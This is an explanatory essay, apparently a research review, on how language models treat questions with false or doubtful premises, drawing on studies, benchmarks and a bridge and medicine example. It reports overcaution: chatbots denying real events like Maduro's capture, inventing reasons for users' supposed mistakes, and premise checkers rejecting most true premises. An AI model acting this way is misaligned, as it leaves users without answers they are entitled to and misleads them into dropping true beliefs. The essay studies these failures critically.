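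Perplexity told WIRED that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model. The suspicion led the system to put less effort into the question, although a quick search would have shown that the premise was true.

ChatGPT had no record of the capture because it didn't search, but that doesn't explain why it denied the capture. It treated the lack of a record as proof that the event hadn't happened, then offered unsupported explanations for the user's belief. Perplexity accurately added that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it still dismissed the premise.

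These were four replies on one morning, so they don't show how often chatbots deny real events.

### True beliefs that users give up

WIRED thought few people would believe ChatGPT over every news organisation in the world. But a user who asks about a small town's bridge has much less evidence to weigh against a model's denial, and may give up a correct belief.

The best evidence that this can happen is an experiment in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023). They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Some participants in each group also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 below every headline.

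ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling four false, confirming three and being unsure about 13. Seeing its verdicts lowered people's belief in the four wrongly rejected headlines by about 13 percentage points, compared with seeing no fact-checks. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did, mostly by raising belief in true headlines.

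A user may defend their own premise more firmly than a stranger's headline, especially if they have seen the evidence themselves. A user whose grandmother's diary records the closure will probably trust the diary, while someone who half-remembers the closure from a school visit may not trust their memory. The experiment also used a model that is now several generations old, but this matters less here because the experiment measured how people react to a wrong verdict.

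People also follow incorrect warnings that don't come from AI. Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found this in three experiments with 1,313 people that used misplaced labels on news headlines. They argue that the habit makes sense because most labels people see are written by other people and are usually right.

The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people are somewhat more prone to disbelieve true news than to believe false news. This tendency didn't differ significantly between news about politics, Covid-19 and other subjects. If the same is true of the claims people ask chatbots about, a false alarm pushes users towards a mistake they already tend to make.

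A false alarm can do serious harm. If a model wrongly tells a user that the two tablets interact, the user may stop taking one of them, perhaps the one that controls their blood pressure. The earlier calculation put the harm from a false alarm at 1/99 of the harm from a miss. That ratio is reasonable for a warning that sends the user to a pharmacist, but not for one that makes them stop their treatment.

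### Wasted effort and condescension

In Wagner's test, a model that objected did not answer the question. If Llama did this in ordinary use at the rates above, about half of all users would ask a sound question and get an objection instead of an answer. They would then have to argue, rephrase, or look elsewhere.

Larson's *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models* describes a similar problem in longer conversations. A user asks what follows from a diagnosis, but the model keeps questioning whether there was one. Larson says that the model is then working on a different problem from the one the user brought. This is an essayist's observation, not a measurement, but it shows why one doubt can do more harm than adding a few seconds of reading. A model that has already mentioned its doubt about the bridge should not repeat it in every later reply.

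A user can also spend a long time trying to correct the model. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) reprints a long dispute with ChatGPT about Maduro's capture and warns that only masochists should read it all.

A false alarm can be insulting too, particularly if the model invents a reason for the user's supposed mistake. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, wrote that Perplexity "wrongly blamed the user". The Tow Center had a worse worry, that a confident denial could persuade users that somebody had manipulated them. Those users might then distrust other accurate news reports.

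The evidence here consists of a few examples, so it is unclear how much users mind being wrongly corrected. But a model can avoid much of the offence by not guessing where the user went wrong. "I have no record of this" conveys as much about the evidence as a paragraph on misinformation, and sounds far less condescending if the user turns out to be right.

### Warnings that users learn to ignore

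So far, the harm has come from users believing the model. After enough false alarms, they may stop believing it even when it is right.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined false alarms in settings such as cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most people adjusted to an alarm's reliability, responding less often when a smaller share of its warnings was genuine. In an example close to the tablets question, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but a clinician who dismisses alerts all day can easily dismiss an important one.

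If users came to heed a chatbot's objections only as often as the objections were right, they would heed Llama's about 16% of the time under the blanket instruction. Warnings would then prevent about 16% of the harm from misses, and the threshold for mentioning a doubt about the tablets would rise from 1% to about 6%. A 2% suspicion would no longer be worth stating. A developer who makes a model object to everything could therefore make its most important warnings less useful.

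The decision rule leaves out this loss because it applies to one question at a time. Each false alarm makes a user slightly less likely to heed the next warning, so F should be higher than a single user's annoyance would suggest. This applies most to people who use the same chatbot every day, and hardly at all to someone who asks it one question.

The comparison with alarms is imperfect. A pilot or nurse may hear the same sound many times in a shift, with no explanation. A chatbot objects less often, and its objections vary in content and come with an explanation. Users can therefore judge each one on its merits, and may keep trusting objections about medicines after seeing bad ones about bridges. But an explanation can also make a wrong objection more convincing, as in the Maduro case.

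*What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* reports that readers who notice a warning on social media often ignore it unless it interrupts what they are doing. A chatbot that objects instead of answering does interrupt the user, so its correct warnings are harder to ignore, but its false alarms are also more annoying.

Experience probably explains why people follow wrong labels in Horne and Nevo's experiments but disregard unreliable alarms. People trust labels because most of those they have seen were right, whereas workers with a faulty alarm have learned not to trust it. A new chatbot user may believe its false alarms at first, then learn to ignore its warnings.

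### Silence as approval

When a model objects to some premises, users may assume that it has checked the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied the same inference in readers of news headlines. They reasoned that if a headline had no warning, fact-checkers might have approved it or never looked at it, and that some readers would assume they had approved it.

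In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The label lowered the average rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the ratings of unlabelled headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Both effects were small, but the unwanted one was about a third as large as the intended one. Of the participants asked about it, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines.

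A second experiment, with 1,568 people who sometimes share political news, used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. Without labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. With labels, this fell to 16.1% for false headlines with the stamp but rose to 36.2% for those without it.

Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a reader who reasons correctly should find unlabelled headlines somewhat more credible. Users should likewise find a premise somewhat more credible when a chatbot doesn't challenge it. If every question came with the instruction and 13% of premises were false, Llama would leave 374 true premises and 34 false ones unchallenged out of 1,000. An unchallenged premise would therefore have about an 8% chance of being false, down from 13%. Users go wrong only if they assume that an unchallenged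 premise is certain to be true.

A similar inference might explain another result from DeVerna and colleagues. When ChatGPT said it was unsure about a false headline, belief in that headline rose by about nine percentage points. Of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true, so participants who noticed that it readily called headlines false had some reason to take "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true. This explanation is tentative because the result is based on only two false headlines.

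Unlike the other harms, implied truth doesn't depend on false alarms. Even if a model's every objection were correct, the false premises it missed would gain some credibility. Experiments on headlines can't show whether the effect is stronger or weaker for chatbots. It could be stronger because a model that doesn't question the bridge closure usually goes on to explain it. But that explanation may convince the user by itself, whatever the model did with earlier questions, which would make the effect weaker.

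Pennycook and colleagues found that when they also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, people no longer treated the unstamped headlines as verified. People also became slightly less willing to share the unstamped headlines than when there were no stamps at all. A chatbot could similarly say which premises it had checked, such as the date of the flood but not the length of the closure. This would make answers longer and require the chatbot to actually check those premises.

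## Checking a premise before answering

The standard procedure for checking premises is to list the ones in a question, look for evidence on each, judge each one, and only then answer. Wang and colleagues, whose sample of real chats gave the 13% base rate, trace this procedure to a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues. Many later methods follow the same steps.

### The procedure on the bridge question

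For the bridge question, the list might include the premises that the town had a bridge in 1911, that a flood struck that year, that the bridge closed afterwards, and that it stayed closed for two years. The system searches for documents about each premise, such as county histories and old newspapers. A model reads the results and judges each premise. If they all pass, it explains the closure, and if one fails, it corrects that premise.

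Models rarely list premises that the question doesn't assume. Han, Park and Lee (2023), in *PreWoMe*, checked 395 presuppositions that GPT-4 had drawn from 150 questions and found that the questions did assume 391 of them. Missed premises are much harder to measure. Wang and Blanco had GPT-4o list the assumptions behind each question, and it wrote 4.7 on average, nearly all correct. They couldn't calculate the share it missed because nobody can list every assumption. For example, a question about ice cubes arguably assumes that water can freeze in the shape of a cube.

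The false assumption behind a question may be one that the question doesn't state. Wang and Blanco give the example "Why can bald people grow beards?", where the stated fact is true. Another of their examples asks how we can see the moon in the middle of the day. The person asking knows that the moon is visible then, but wrongly expects to see it only at night. A system that turns either question into a statement and looks it up will find that the statement is true.

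Wang and Blanco measured how much this matters on the Reddit questions. A program built to verify facts scored at most 54 out of 100, even with evidence that people had selected. GPT-4o scored 63 when asked whether the question contained a false assumption, and about 70 when asked to list the assumptions and judge them one by one. The bridge question may also contain a hidden assumption of this kind, since the user seems to think the flood caused the closure. A newspaper report that the bridge was shut until 1913 would confirm the closure without showing that the flood caused it.

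The search can also return the wrong documents. Irrelevant evidence accounted for 24% of the 300 errors that Wang and Blanco examined. For a question about opening the door in a house, the search found a passage about open houses, the events landlords hold for prospective tenants. In the bridge example, a likely mistake is finding another town with the same name. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a benchmark on which search agents noticed factual errors more easily than ambiguous names.

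Judging a premise is easy when a document contradicts it outright. If a user asks when people stopped using lead in pencils, a passage stating that nobody used lead for writing is enough to reject the premise. But for "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?", the model has to combine the evidence that the fault is of a type that destroys no crust with the evidence that most volcanoes form where crust is being destroyed.

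GPT-4 was much worse at this step than at the first. Working from memory, it recognised 74% of the false-premise questions in the test by Han and colleagues and wrongly found a false premise in 7% of the normal ones. Biomedical experts curated the normal questions, so they were probably easier to tell apart from the false-premise ones than real users' questions would be.

Small errors in judging premises also add up. Wang and Blanco count a question as sound only if all its premises pass. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true premises, and its errors are independent. It then has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of objecting needlessly to a sound question with five premises.

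Finally, the model has to correct the right premise. Wang and Blanco told GPT-4o that each of 300 questions contained a false assumption and asked it to explain the problem. It identified the right assumption in 86% of the questions that came from search queries, but in only 67% of those from Reddit.

### Catching false premises at the expense of sound questions

Wang and colleagues tested whether methods for catching false premises also work on ordinary questions. They used the search queries in (QA)², the Reddit questions, the cancer questions from Zhu and colleagues, and Syn-QA², which swaps names in facts from the database Wikidata. Syn-QA² includes, for example, a question about the year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and small open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They ran most methods with no documents, with the four most relevant passages,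 and with every passage collected for the question. Gemini could also search the web.

Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, 5 meant a clear correction with an explanation, and 1 meant ignoring or repeating the error. On a sound question, 5 meant a normal answer, and 1 meant telling the user that something was false. The table gives Gemini's average scores on the cancer questions without documents, calculated from the published results. The last column assumes that 13% of questions have a false premise.

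| Method | False-premise questions | Sound questions | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Extract and check the premises | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| Use a prompt tuned on false-premise questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| First ask whether the question has a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

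In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method overall at a realistic base rate. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question is a partial exception. It tied with plain answering when averaged over Gemini's four document settings on the cancer questions, and it corrected more false premises. But on the Reddit questions without documents, plain answering scored higher, 4.85 to 4.56.

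Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model for the cancer questions on unbalanced examples. All the cancer examples had false premises, and all the examples with sound premises were about other subjects. The model then objected to all 100 sound cancer questions, apparently because it had learned to treat cancer itself as a sign of a false premise.

The weighted average counts a point lost on a false premise the same as a point lost on a sound question, which is hard to defend when the questions are about cancer. If a point lost on a false premise counted about seven times as much, extracting and checking the premises would score the same as answering without checking them.

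### Why the checkers reject so much

To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues gave models correctly extracted premises, so the models only had to judge whether each was true or false. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's results.

| Evidence | False cancer premises rejected | True cancer premises accepted | False factual premises rejected | True factual premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
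| Four passages | 95% | 27% | 95% | 68% |
| All passages | 98% | 25% | 95% | 66% |
| Web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |

The factual premises come from Syn-QA². On the cancer premises, the high rejection rates mostly reflect Gemini's tendency to answer "false" even when the premise is true. Letting it reason first usually made it accept even fewer true cancer premises. In most settings, small models accepted fewer true premises than Gemini did, and too much text could make this worse. Llama 3 8B accepted 23% of the true factual premises without documents, 44% with four passages, and 13% with all of them.

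These rates determine how much a verdict should change the model's estimate that a premise is false. Suppose that estimate starts at 20%. Without documents, Gemini labeled 93% of false cancer premises false, but also 67% of true ones, so a verdict of "false" raises the probability only to 26%. On the factual premises with web search, the same verdict raises it to 50%. A verdict of "true" is much more informative, lowering the probability to about 5% for the cancer premises and 2% for the factual ones. A developer could use this checker to clear premises, but shouldn't use it to contest them.

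The study probably understates how well the checkers could do. The prompt allowed only "true" or "false", so a model with no evidence had to guess. Patients' questions also contain private facts, such as a nephew's diagnosis, that no document can confirm. Only Gemini could search the web, and Wang and colleagues say the open models might have done better with wider sources.

Other limits could affect the comparison in either direction. Gemini graded its own replies as well as those of other models. A comparison with three graduate students supported using Gemini as a judge, but it left out the cancer questions, which need medical expertise. The 13% base rate is probably too low for medical questions, and the annotators agreed on only 85% of the questions behind it. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) also points out that some assumptions in (QA)² are unverifiable or can become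 true later, such as that a television series is coming to a streaming service.

### What an empty search shows

Wang and colleagues blame the trade-off on checkers that treat a premise as false whenever they find no support for it.

One remedy is to allow a third verdict, "insufficient", for claims the evidence doesn't address. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic claims produced by a language model, lets the checker call a claim "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. Without that rule, the checker tends to mistake missing evidence for contradiction and labels too many claims false. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) builds a similar rule into training by penalising a model that keeps its verdict after the supporting evidence has been removed.

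A checker can also be too reluctant to call something false. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that models used as judges often didn't mark a claim false unless a passage explicitly refuted it. When a film was described as science fiction, human annotators accepted that it wasn't a horror film, but the models left the question undecided. The models with 27 and 122 billion parameters left more decidable claims undecided than the one with 9 billion, so greater size didn't help.

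"Insufficient" is an honest verdict, but it doesn't tell the model what to do next. The decision rule needs a probability, and an empty search, like a missing memory, can change it a lot or hardly at all. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the premise is false. Let d be the probability that the search would find a record if the premise were true. Assume for now that a false premise leaves no record. The search is then certain to come back empty if the premise is false, and has a 1 − d chance of doing so if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the premise is false after an empty search is

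p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose the model starts with a probability of p = 0.2 that the bridge closure isn't real. If a search would find a real closure 90% of the time, finding nothing raises this probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 0.71. If a search would find one only 30% of the time, the probability rises to just 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.56) = 0.26. The table gives other cases.

| Probability false before the search | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
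|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

A checker that labels a premise false after every empty search treats d, the chance that the search would find evidence if the premise were true, as close to 1. For the closure of a small town's bridge in 1911, d could easily be below 0.5, because somebody must have written about the closure and put the text online, the search must return it, and the model must notice it. If those chances are 60%, 80% and 90%, d is about 0.43, and an empty search raises p, the probability that the premise is false, from 0.2 to about 0.31.

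Search agents sometimes miss evidence that exists. *CocoonBench* (2026) required agents to follow evidence across several languages. In 9.6% of the classifiable errors, the agent had searched in all the necessary languages but never reached the pages leading to the answer. In other failures, the answer was already in the search results or on a page the agent had opened.

When a model finds no record of an event, it can roughly estimate how likely its search was to find one by searching for a similar event that it knows happened. For example, a user might say that a town's bridge was once closed for two years. If the model finds the 1911 flood in the town's newspaper, along with routine notices about roads, the paper would probably have covered the closure too. If it finds nothing about the town before 1950, the lack of results about the bridge is very little evidence that the closure didn't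 happen. Rewording the same search ten times doesn't provide ten independent pieces of evidence, because every version will miss a newspaper that nobody has scanned.

The assumption that a false premise leaves no record often fails. If the bridge had reopened after a month, the newspaper might have reported it. Suppose a search would find such a report 50% of the time if the closure were false, but would find evidence of the closure only 30% of the time if it were real. An empty search then lowers p, the probability that the premise is false, from 0.2 to 0.15, because the search was more likely to find a report of a reopening than evidence of a real closure. So it makes sense to search for evidence against the premise as well as for it. *FALCA* (2026) has one agent try to refute another's proposed answer, with instructions to look for contrary evidence first and to distinguish a contradiction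 from missing evidence.

### Records that are complete

In some databases, anything not recorded is false. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, from the late 1970s, described CO-OP, a program that answered questions in English from a database. Kaplan was trying to fix a fault in other systems of the time. If a user asked which students had failed a course in spring 1977, and nobody had taught the course that term, a typical system returned an empty list, so the user might conclude that everyone had passed.

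CO-OP represented a question as a chain of linked sets. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" links students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. If the whole query returned nothing, the program ran smaller queries on connected parts of the chain, such as linguistics courses, and reported the smallest part that returned nothing. If the database listed no linguistics courses, CO-OP replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

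This worked because the database was supposed to list every course, so a course that wasn't listed didn't exist. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption. In the formula, d is 1, so an empty result is conclusive.

CO-OP also avoided needless objections by checking the user's assumptions only when the direct answer was empty. A question with an ordinary answer never triggered a correction and took no extra time. However, CO-OP missed some false assumptions. In 1981, Joshi and Kaplan conceded that a question can have an answer and still assume something false. For example, asking for the youngest assistant professor's salary suggests that there are several assistant professors, but the database will return a salary even if there is only one.

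Even a complete database covers only its own subject. In Kaplan's sample session, CO-OP's database covers the users and projects of one atmospheric research centre. When a department head asks who sponsors research in computer science, CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of anyone who does. That is a reasonable report on those records, but it would have been absurd to say that nobody sponsors research in computer science.

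*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models understand this limit. In one example, a user asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the model sees a list of titles that don't contain it. If the list is an official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 search results, or an index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. The titles are the same in all three cases, so a model can answer all three correctly only by considering what the list covers.

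Models from three families often answered "no" when the list was incomplete. They were good at recognising a complete source even without being told it was complete, but they tended to treat partial sources as complete too. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified denials with needless "unknown" answers. The pattern also appeared with real documents, including drug labels, although its strength varied between models and sources.

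Drug labels matter for the tablets question, where an empty search supports the premise instead of counting against it, because the premise is that two medicines *don't* interact. If the premise again starts with a 5% chance of being false, the model should warn the user unless the search lowers that chance below the 1% threshold. If the source would list a real interaction 90% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to about 0.5%, and the model can answer normally. If it would list one only 70% of the time, the chance is still about 1.6%, so the model should still warn the user. The source has to list at least 81% of real interactions for an empty search to meet the threshold. A full interaction database might list that many, but the summary at the top of a label probably wouldn't.

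### Evidence that contradicts and evidence that misleads

Some systems object only when they find a contradiction. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns each question into a short logical statement, such as "Nominated(film, award)", and looks for matching facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. If the facts conflict with the statement, the system adds a note to the question saying that its premise is false. Otherwise, the model receives the question unchanged.

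On questions built from a knowledge graph, the method's best version caught 94% of false premises and wrongly flagged 1% of true ones. GPT-4o-mini, asked directly without the graph, caught 44% and wrongly flagged 27%. But the test was close to Kaplan's situation, because the same kind of database supplied both the questions and the facts for checking them. On claims written from Wikipedia sentences, the method again caught 94% of false claims but wrongly flagged 16% of true ones. That rose to 39% when it searched with the original wording instead of the logical statement.

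For Qwen2.5, adding a note only to questions where the system had found a conflict also worked better than a general warning. The note raised accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2%, while telling the model that every question might contain a false premise lowered it to 86.7%. For GPT-4o-mini, the two methods did equally well.

If the model strictly followed Qin and colleagues' rule on the bridge question, it would explain the closure after an empty search. The rule treats an empty search as no evidence about the premise, which is nearly right when d is 0.3 but badly wrong when d is 0.9.

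A system that relies on search also has to handle false results. *DRNOISE* (2026) planted attractive false answers among the sources available to research agents. Agents that adopted a false answer tended to search less and read fewer of the underlying records. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), agents reached false conclusions after reading credible-looking documents that supported those conclusions. The documents' apparent authority and style mattered considerably, but adding more documents after the first had little effect. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

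How much a model should trust a document that supports the user's premise depends on how likely a false premise is to find support. Suppose the premise has probability p of being false before the search, and the search would find apparent support with probability d if the premise is true and s if it is false. Once support is found, the probability that the premise is false is ps / (ps + (1 − p)d). With p = 0.2 and d = 0.9, this is about 0.08 if s is 0.3. If s is also 0.9, it stays at 0.2, so the search has provided no evidence. Popular cancer myths may have a high s because many web pages repeat them. An invented detail about a small town's bridge is much less likely to have a page supporting it, although one local website with a wrong date would be enough.

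### When to search

Searching to check every premise would be slow, and the formula for the value of a check shows that many searches wouldn't be worthwhile. A common shortcut, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls confidence-based gating, is to search when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This makes sense for facts the model has forgotten but works poorly for premises because, as Wagner found, a model's confidence in its answer is a weak indicator of whether the premise is sound.

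Models that decide for themselves when to search also respond to superficial features of a question. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions they couldn't answer from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the questions that contained a reference to time, such as "2025" or "recent", but on only 77% to 82% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions with a time reference and 2% of those without. The tablets question has no time reference, although an up-to-date source could settle it.

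*MetaRAG* (2026) trains models to search when they need to. At each step, it compares the model's confidence that it can answer with whether it searches, so that training can discourage both needless searches and premature answers. Training for premises would need a different comparison, because a model may be confident that it can explain the closure without having considered whether the bridge closed.

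A better trigger for searching would be a specific doubt about a premise that the answer depends on. A probe of the model's internal state could help choose which questions to search, as it helped choose which ones to challenge. A false alarm would then usually delay the answer by a few seconds instead of making the model deny a true premise. The search tests from late 2026 don't show how well this would work, because they measure missed evidence, misleading documents and decisions to search, rather than how agents treat a mix of true and false premises from users.

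Like a question to the user, a search is pointless if no likely result would change the model's reply. Suppose the model starts with p = 0.2 for the bridge, and the two errors are equally harmful. If d is 0.3 and only evidence of a closure could turn up, an empty search raises p to 0.26, and a successful one lowers it. Either way, p stays below the threshold of 0.5, so the model would give the same answer. The search becomes useful for this decision if d is above 0.75, or if the search has a reasonable chance of finding a report that the bridge reopened.

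## Forms of answer between acceptance and denial

Checking a premise often does little to resolve the doubt, so the model has to reply without knowing whether the premise is true. It can answer conditionally, attribute the premise to the user, or briefly flag the doubt and then answer. It can also flag the doubt first and withhold the risky part of the answer, ask the user a question, point to a source that could settle it, or refuse to answer. Replies often combine several of these.

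### Answering while leaving the premise open

A conditional answer to the bridge question might begin "If the bridge did stay closed for two years, the most likely reason is money." The model is then saying that a closure that long would probably be due to money, but not that it happened. On its own, "It was lack of money that kept the bridge closed" implies that the bridge was closed, but it loses that implication when it follows an "if" clause that supposes the closure. The doubtful premise therefore has to go in the "if" clause. "If the county was short of money, that's why the bridge stayed closed for two years" still implies that the bridge was closed that long.

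A conditional answer suits moderate doubt about something harmless. People who are sure the condition holds will ignore it, and the person who stated the premise is usually sure. A user who believes two medicines don't interact will read "If they don't interact, leave four hours between them" as "Leave four hours between them." A bare "if" therefore does little for the user who most needs a warning. In a long answer, the model can also drop the condition and later state as fact that "the closure ruined the town's shops".

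With attribution, the model reports the premise as something the user or someone else said, as in "Your grandmother's diary records a two-year closure." The model asserts only that they said it. Attribution suits premises that mix private facts with public ones, as in "Your pharmacist told you they don't interact."

Attribution also suits requests for one-sided writing. A system prompt is a set of instructions that developers place before each conversation to help guide the model. Under Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a model asked for persuasive writing should present the best case a position's defenders would make, then end with opposing views or disputed facts.

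Attributing a premise to its source doesn't by itself tell the user that the model doubts it. The wording can also undo the attribution. In "Your pharmacist says they don't interact, so four hours is fine", the "so" turns the report into a reason for the advice, which then appears to have the pharmacist's authority. "You claim" signals doubt but sounds like an accusation.

A brief flag before the answer states the model's doubt and the reason for it: "I couldn't confirm that the closure lasted two years, which seems long for a town with one crossing. If it did, money is the most likely reason." This works when the user would want to know about the doubt and the answer is still worth having. But a long answer can outweigh the flag. A user who reads one sentence of doubt and then three paragraphs about county finances has read far more that supports the closure than counts against it. If the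 model thinks the closure probably never happened, it should cut the explanation to a line or leave it out.

### Holding part of the answer back

For the tablets, the model can start by flagging its doubt and leave out the dosing interval, which could hurt the user if the medicines interact. It can still explain that spacing doses doesn't prevent every interaction, and say who could check the two medicines today. The reply fails if the model misjudges which part of the answer is dangerous. It also fails if the model mentions that "most people leave a few hours", because that gives the user an interval anyway. A user whose premise was true also goes without an interval, and may take one from a worse source.

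Developers already divide some answers in this way. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of a mistake a model can make even when it understands its task. The suggested remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving people the information they need to decide for themselves. For illegal drugs, Anthropic has Claude warn about dangerous interactions but withhold doses and timing, though for a reason unrelated to doubtful premises.

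Asking the user a question commits the model to very little, though it suggests that the reply will affect the model's answer. A question is useful only if the user can answer it and some reply would change what the model does. "What active ingredients do the boxes list?" could be useful because the user can read the names off the boxes and the model may be confusing one medicine with another. If the model asks "Where did you come across the two-year closure?", it can learn whether the user read about it in a diary or half remembers it from a school visit. "Are you sure?" gives the user nothing to check, and most people will just say yes.

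Some users never answer a clarifying question, so a reply that only asks one may be all they get. Anthropic has Claude try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. The October 2026 Model Spec similarly has the model cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where it can and seek clarification as needed, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For the tablets, addressing the query first means telling the user to have the pair checked, and the model doesn't have to give an interval.

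A model that points to a source is claiming that the source could settle the matter. The user knows where to look and what to look for if the model says "The town newspaper for 1911 to 1913 should show when the bridge reopened", but not if it says "check a reliable source". Pointing to a source doesn't help if the record doesn't exist, if the user can't reach it in time, or if the model has made it up. Anthropic tells Claude to say so when it gives a web address, name or figure that it can't verify. A model unsure which archive holds the newspaper should describe the kind of record rather than invent an archive's name.

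Refusing to answer lets the model avoid taking a position on the premise, but it doesn't help the user. It makes sense when the user's word is weak evidence for the premise and any useful answer would do harm if the premise were false. For example, Anthropic's rules let Claude reproduce song lyrics and poems only if they first appeared before 1929. Claude must judge the date from its own knowledge, not the user's claim, and decline if it is unsure. Someone who wants the lyrics has a motive to give an early date, and any harm falls on somebody else. In the tablets example, the user wants to be safe and would suffer the harm, so a warning serves them better than a refusal.

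### What a useful flag contains

A good flag includes the doubtful premise, the reason for doubt and a way to resolve it. In the bridge example, the model could write, "I'm not sure the bridge stayed closed for two years. Towns with one crossing usually put up a temporary one sooner, and I found no report of the closure. The local newspaper for 1912 should show whether the bridge was still shut." A general warning such as "Some of this information may be inaccurate" applies to any reply and doesn't tell the user what to check.

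Naming the premise also shows the user that the model is not questioning the flood. Giving the reason for the doubt lets them weigh it against what they know. A user with a diary entry from 1912 has better evidence than a generalisation about towns and can dismiss the doubt at once. Without the reason, they might assume the model had found evidence against the premise and give up a correct belief. The model should also describe the limits of a search that finds nothing, as in "I found nothing, but the newspapers I could search begin in 1950", so that the user knows the search is weak evidence against the premise.

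Two or three sentences are usually enough to flag the doubt. Anthropic asks for caveats to be brief and for most of the reply to go to the main answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". A model can achieve both aims by replacing several vague caveats with one specific one. It can cut apologies, general remarks about AI making mistakes, and guesses about how the user went wrong. If the doubt is slight and the subject harmless, it can also cut the reason for the doubt and write only "assuming the closure did last two years". With medicines it should keep the reason, because otherwise the warning looks like the standard advice to see a pharmacist, which people skip.

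If several premises are doubtful, the model should flag the one the answer depends on most. A list of five doubts would bury it.

The flag belongs beside the claim it concerns. Anthropic has Claude disclose that it can't verify a fact where it states that fact, rather than in a general note at the end. Text that the user will copy needs more care. If someone asks for the wording of the memorial plaque, people who read the plaque won't see a flag placed above the draft. The model can instead write "The flood of 1911 damaged the bridge", leave out the two years, and tell the user why.

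### Replies at three levels of suspicion

The tables give invented replies to both questions. The percentages are the probability that the premise is false. They are much lower for the tablets because a missed interaction could do far more harm.

| Suspicion | Reply to the bridge question |
|---|---|
| Low (10%) | "I don't know this bridge's history, so I can only suggest likely reasons. Long closures after a flood often came down to money, or to a dispute over who should pay for repairs." |
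| Middling (45%) | "If the bridge did stay closed for two years, the likeliest reasons are money or a dispute over who should pay. I couldn't confirm the closure, though, and two years is long for a town with one crossing. The local newspaper for 1912 should show whether it was still shut." |
| High (80%) | "I doubt that the bridge stayed closed for two years. The local newspaper covered the flood and the road repairs that followed, but I found nothing in it about a long closure. Where did you come across the two years? A diary or a council record from the time could change my view." |

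When the chance that the closure never happened is 10%, the model doesn't question the closure but admits that it doesn't know the cause. It has no record of this bridge, so a confident explanation would be invented even if the closure were real. At 80%, the model gives no explanation, because it would probably be explaining something that didn't happen. It still says "I doubt" rather than denying the closure, since newspapers don't report everything.

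| Suspicion | Reply to the tablets question |
|---|---|
| Low (1%) | "Ask a pharmacist to check these two together before you take both, because I couldn't rule out an interaction. If they find none, they can confirm how far apart to take them." |
| Middling (5%) | "Please have a pharmacist check this pair before you take both. I have a faint memory of a warning about them, though I may be confusing one with a similar medicine. I've left out an interval because spacing doses doesn't prevent every interaction. If you already take both on prescription, don't stop either one, but call the pharmacist today." |
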